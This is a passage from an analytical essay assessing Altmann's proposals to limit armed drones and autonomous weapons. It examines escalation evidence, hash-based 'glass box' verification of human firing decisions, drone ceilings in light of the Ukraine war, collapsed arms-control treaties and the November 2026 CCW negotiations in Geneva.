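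Altmann and Sauer cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as evidence that programs reacting to each other can escalate out of control. High-speed computer trading played an essential part in a sudden collapse on the New York Stock Exchange, which ended after automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. A year later, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million.

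The comparison is sound but limited. Separate owners had written programs that each made sense alone but together produced a result nobody wanted. The problem would be worse for hostile armed forces, which cannot test their software against each other beforehand and have no circuit breaker. Altmann and Sauer point out that states have no authority above them, as traders on a stock exchange do.

Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Trading programs exist to trade, whereas a commander can set a weapon to hold its fire. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders have a selfish reason to keep humans involved, because autonomous weapons could destroy the commanders' own forces faster than anyone could intervene. A shoot-out between drones also need not lead to war. Unless governments have automated their whole response, someone still has to decide whether to send more forces,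 and that decision need not be made at machine speed. The risk of war therefore depends a good deal on how people react to losing a machine.

### Is force easier to start?

Altmann's worry that drones lower the threshold for using force has held up well. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower it by making force look less risky to the state that uses them. Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist and US Air Force reserve officer who is the main critic of the idea that drones cause escalation, agrees on this point. His *Wargame of Drones* (2022) cites earlier studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

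His 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, describes the result as a moral hazard in which leaders take more military action because each action seems to risk little. Schleusener's discussion of the book reports that players in its war games accepted more risk of escalation when the aircraft had no crew. Recent events fit this argument. According to the MIT News article *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025, and about 100 countries now have access to military drones.

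Many drones only carry out surveillance, so more missions need not lead to more wars. Lin-Greenberg discusses a theory by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim that surveillance drones help prevent war, because a state that knows it is being watched finds it harder to prepare an attack in secret. This theory does not count against Altmann's proposed ban, which would have left unarmed reconnaissance drones legal.

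### Is a clash harder to contain?

The best evidence on containment goes against Altmann, at least for remotely controlled drones. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

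| | Drone lost | Crewed aircraft lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Teams that recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Teams that planned to recover remains or wreckage by force | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

The teams' discussions differed as much as their plans. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator", and its members joked about sending Katunia a bill. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The teams that lost drones still worried about looking weak, so they chose diplomatic protests, threats and shows of force.

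Seven teams is a very small sample, but if three of them would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued.

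Real incidents follow the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million. The United States answered with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

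These results address only part of Altmann's argument. The drone in the game was unarmed and flown by a human. The scenario also fixed Katunia's behaviour in advance, so the game could not show a cycle of action and reaction. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot at a rival's drones because they expect little retaliation. The 2025 incidents in Europe look similar. MIT News notes that NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the Russian drones, but intercepted three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonian airspace that September without trying to shoot them down. States may therefore show restraint after each drone loss but lose more drones, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

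India and Pakistan came closer to Altmann's conditions in May 2025, when the two nuclear-armed neighbours sent large numbers of drones against each other. The fighting ended in a ceasefire after four days. Both sides also used missiles and crewed aircraft, so the episode is weak evidence of the effect of the drones alone.

Autonomous systems may behave differently. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a war game on them for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all of them had autonomous systems. Players changed the level of autonomy to show their resolve, and the machines' speed then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse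 than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

This is the mechanism Altmann feared, but the study was exploratory and a single game cannot show how often it would happen. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, complains that warnings about "flash wars" rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. Its 2023 experiment put 29 experienced security professionals into a simulated crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how advanced the rival's artificial intelligence was and the other did not. The two groups' first responses, chosen from a menu of 24, showed no statistically significant difference.

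CSIS takes this as evidence that artificial intelligence is not inherently escalatory, but the experiment cannot support that conclusion. The experiment compared knowing about the rival's technology with not knowing, and people made all the choices, whereas Altmann was concerned about weapons that fire before people can choose.

The evidence for restraint thus comes from remotely controlled drones, while the evidence for runaway escalation is thinner and comes from autonomous ones. This favours Altmann's fallback, which bans autonomous attack, over the complete ban he preferred. Remotely controlled drones could still make war likelier if they increase the number of clashes by more than they reduce the chance that each one spreads. For example, if they tripled the number of clashes and halved that chance, wars from this cause would become one and a half times as common.

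## Whether the limits could be verified and agreed

Krishnan thought that states could not verify a ban on autonomous weapons, because a drone that waits for a human command can be physically identical to one that attacks by itself. Inspectors would have to examine the software, and he thought no state would allow that.

Altmann agreed with him about the software. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a note written with Altmann, Gubrud (2014) adds that even well-documented code is hard to interpret and that a state could obscure or encrypt it. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that a state could also pass an inspection and upload an autonomous version soon afterwards.

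Inspectors could usually verify older treaties by checking something physical, but artificial intelligence offers nothing comparable to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

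### Checking the human instead of the software

In the 2013 article, Altmann proposed verifying that a person had decided on each attack. Armed forces would record the data from their attacks and let the Red Cross examine them afterwards. But a state that keeps its own recordings can edit them before handing them over. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) described a way to seal the records without revealing them.

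The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. One common type produces a 64-character code whether the file is an hour of video or a one-line message. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. An outsider who holds only the code therefore learns nothing about an attack, but can later check whether the recording is still the original.

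Suppose a remotely controlled drone destroys a truck. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The control station records the video on the operator's screen, a camera view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this recording.
2. At 14:03:20 the operator gives the order to fire. A device at the console calculates the hash of the recording and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be public.
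3. At 14:03:22 the missile leaves the drone. A second glass box on board detects the launch and stores the time, together with a hash of the drone's own data.
4. The console sends its code and time stamp over the radio link, and the glass box on the drone stores those too.
5. Inspectors from an international treaty organisation collect the codes from both boxes on their regular visits.
6. Months later, witnesses report that the drone attacked by itself. The organisation asks the state for the original recordings, calculates the hashes again and compares them with the codes it already holds.

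If the codes match, nobody has altered the recordings since the boxes sealed them. The order came two seconds before the launch, which is consistent with the order having caused it. The drone also holds the console's code, which shows that the two were in contact around that time.

Altmann kept this design in 2024 and added some practical details. The organisation could investigate randomly chosen attacks as well as suspicious ones, and would usually request the data within about a year. It could also download the codes from a national server through a secure channel. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and the necessary cryptography is widely used.

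### What a match cannot prove

A hash protects a recording from later changes, but it cannot show that the recording was accurate when it was made. A state could film an operator pressing a button while the software chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Eleven years later, Altmann still listed cheating and ways to prevent it as subjects for systematic study, so the scheme remains an outline that nobody has tested by trying to cheat it.

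The scheme is also weak at verifying human judgement. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and they want the operator to take an unmistakable action before the weapon fires. A recording would show what was on the screen and for how long. If an operator approved 400 targets in an hour, one every nine seconds, inspectors could reasonably conclude that the machine was deciding. They could learn much less from a recording of an operator who watched one target for two minutes and then accepted the software's suggestion.

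Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but a state that intended to cheat would leave some off the list, and those weapons would leave no codes. Inspectors would then depend on other evidence. Altmann suggests witnesses, internet searches, reactions too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

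Drones that destroy themselves in the attack need a different procedure, because the glass box on board would be lost. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before impact, which requires a working link. In Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drones heavily, and some drones use software to steer themselves on the final approach after the operator has marked a target. If the link fails at that point, investigators could not tell from the recording whether the drone hit the marked target or chose another one.

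The most serious limitation is that verification may come too late to address Altmann's main worry. A check made months later may deter a state from breaking the rules in a long war, but it does little for a country that has just lost its air force in a surprise attack. Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic military targets, but say that matters of strategic concern may need stronger ones. They also warn that a state could secretly prepare an autonomous mode for drones it had declared to be under human control, though they expect large-scale testing of such a mode to be hard to hide. This is less reassuring in a war where remotely controlled drones with more and more automatic functions fly every day.

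The scheme is a better answer to Krishnan's objection on compliance with the laws of war than on stability. Altmann was right that inspectors do not need to read the software to investigate a particular attack, but they could not assure one side in a crisis that the other side's drones would wait for an order.

### Ceilings when drones are ammunition

Altmann proposed to limit the number of remotely controlled vehicles, as the CFE Treaty did for tanks and aircraft. In *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021), Alwardt, an arms-control researcher in Hamburg, doubts that this can work. Alwardt argues that a modern drone's military value depends increasingly on its software and its links to other systems, and less on its hardware. Most of the components come from civilian industry. A high payload used to suggest a military purpose, but civilian drones now carry heavy loads too, and a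 crew can remove the weapons before an inspection. Inspectors therefore see only how a drone is equipped at that moment, and they may not know that it is a weapon until someone uses it as one.

Alwardt also considers rating each drone by its speed, payload, stealth and degree of autonomy. States could demonstrate these features to inspectors, but they could easily hide some of them, and there would be too many drones to test. He therefore wants to add international rules on use, which would restrict where drones may operate, slow some machine decisions or reserve those decisions for people. These rules would apply equally to a converted cargo drone and a purpose-built bomber.

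In 2017 Altmann and Sauer had already treated the control of autonomous weapons as regulating a practice rather than counting weapons. But rules on use also need verification, and Alwardt concedes that no proven method exists. The initial work he cites is Gubrud and Altmann's paper, so his alternative to counting depends on the same unfinished scheme.

The war in Ukraine has undermined the ceilings more than Alwardt's argument has. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, or over 12,000 a day. An operator steers these small aircraft through a video headset, usually straight into the target. In the earlier example of Germany's light drones, the more generous limit was 2,295. At the planned rate, Ukraine would have received that many in less than five hours.

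Russia also uses larger drones in numbers that Altmann did not foresee. Ukrainian officials counted more than 800 Russian attack drones and decoys on one night in September 2025. Four or five such nights would use about as many drones and decoys as the 3,416 combat aircraft that the revised CFE Treaty allowed Russia. Other armed forces are following, and in late 2025 the US Army said it aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years.

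These comparisons are a little unfair, because a ceiling limits what a state holds at one time, not what it uses in a year. But they show that Altmann's model no longer fits most armed drones. The CFE Treaty capped guns but not shells, and a drone that flies once and explodes is closer to a shell than to a gun. Ceilings could still work for large reusable aircraft that need runways and hangars, which inspectors can find and count.

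Altmann's ban on small vehicles partly avoids Alwardt's objection because it also covers unarmed and civilian machines, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a drone was military. The difficulty is where to set the size limit, which he puts at 0.2 to 0.5 metres. Many first-person-view drones have frames roughly 0.3 to 0.45 metres across. A limit of 0.2 metres looks ineffective because it would permit almost all of them. A limit of 0.5 metres looks unacceptable because it would outlaw one of the most important weapons on both sides of the war, along with much of the hobby market that supplies its parts.

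### From four countries to about forty

As far as Altmann knew in 2013, four countries had deployed armed drones. In 2024 he estimated that around 40 countries possessed them, with around 30 producing or developing their own. The first figure counts deployment and the second counts possession, but that difference cannot explain a tenfold increase.

No reliable newer total exists. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems*, part of an online course on arms control, also gives about 40 for the early 2020s. It describes who has bought what as almost impossible to track using public sources, and several projects that used to keep count have stopped.

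Altmann still thought a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for security and easiest to verify, but he concluded that "this train has left the station" because too many countries owned them and would not give them up soon. In 2013 he had not expected such a ban soon either, but only four countries would have had to scrap any drones then, compared with around 40 by 2024.

Altmann thought a preventive ban on autonomous attack was still possible. In his view, apart from systems for close defence, weapons that search an area and choose their own targets did not yet exist in 2024, although armed forces may have used early models in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023. So armed forces would not have to give up anything they depended on. He warned that this opportunity might disappear within a few years.

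By late 2026, a ban on autonomous weapons would have had to remove some already in use, though far fewer than a ban on remotely controlled drones would. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports as fact that countries are developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed forces have deployed such drones in a few conflicts but not yet on a wide scale.

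Altmann's 2013 judgement that informal restraint would be enough for armed surface boats now looks mistaken. These were then mostly small motorboats with light weapons, but Ukraine has since packed boats of that size with explosives and used them to sink several Russian warships, including the missile corvette *Ivanovets* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* in early 2024.

Altmann also hoped that the withdrawal from Afghanistan planned for 2014 would remove the most urgent motive for American and British drone strikes. But some American troops stayed until 2021, and both countries started using armed drones against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where British Reapers began flying in 2014.

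### The treaties he wanted to build on

Altmann's fallback relied on existing agreements, and the strongest of them have gone.

| Instrument | What has happened since 2013 |
| --- | --- |
| CFE Treaty | Defunct; Russia withdrew in November 2023 and NATO members suspended their participation |
| INF Treaty | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew over alleged Russian violations |
| New START | Expired in February 2026 |
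| Missile Technology Control Regime | Still operating, but the United States has applied looser rules to slower drones since 2020 |
| Vienna Document | Still valid in 2024 |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Still operating and still voluntary; its aircraft category now names uncrewed combat aircraft |
| Arms Trade Treaty | New; in force since 2014, with 116 parties |

Armed drones added to the dispute over the INF Treaty but did not cause these collapses. According to Nonproliferation eLearning, Russia argued that the treaty covered long-range American drones, and the United States disagreed. Altmann had expected this kind of disagreement over classification.

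For years, the export regime's rules were a main reason why the United States sold its best armed drones only to close allies. China, which was not a member, sold its own drones around the world, and Turkey built a drone industry after failing to import American models. In 2020 the United States decided to treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour under the regime's looser category, partly to help American companies sell more. Altmann had wanted wider export controls, but these events suggest that controls among only some suppliers mainly shift sales to other suppliers.

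The surviving measures mostly require openness or regulate trade. The UN register can record that a country has imported armed drones, and the Arms Trade Treaty can restrict a sale, but neither limits how many a country may build or keep.

### Geneva, November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that regulates each kind of weapon in a separate protocol. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. But there is a precedent for a preventive ban under the convention. A 1995 protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war.

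Government experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" under a mandate adopted in 2023 (quoted in Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, 2025). Their working description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is close to Altmann's definition of autonomy, covering weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. The experts agreed on a final set of elements in September 2026, and a review conference met in November to decide what to do with them.

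Most states wanted a treaty. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States and Israel were two of the four countries that had armed drones in service in 2013.

The proposals for the next mandate differed on the legal force of the result and the time allowed. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, presents them alongside the conference's final document.

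| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

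In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), a treaty advocate who covered the talks, reports in the commentary *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that an earlier draft had used the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia refused both. Under the final document, the experts are to recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

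The new mandate still goes further than the old one, because the experts must now draft the instrument itself, not only its elements. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see it less positively. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

For Altmann's proposals, the content of any limits matters as much as their legal form. The conference endorsed the September elements. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, area and time of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. These measures resemble Krishnan's 2009 restrictions more than Altmann's requirement that a human decide on every attack. The Red Cross noted that the experts had not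 agreed on any prohibitions, even of autonomous weapons aimed at people.

The mandate is also limited to humanitarian law. It does not cover arms races, surprise attack or remotely controlled drones. An agreement in 2028 could therefore address many of the campaign's concerns about civilians and still allow two hostile fleets of autonomous aircraft to face each other over the sea.

The experts next meet in March 2027 under the same consensus rule. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s, and Løvold argues that they now have to. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. That may be enough to build a norm against machines that kill people. But Altmann fears surprise attacks between rival military powers, and the United States, Russia and China could all stay out of the treaty.
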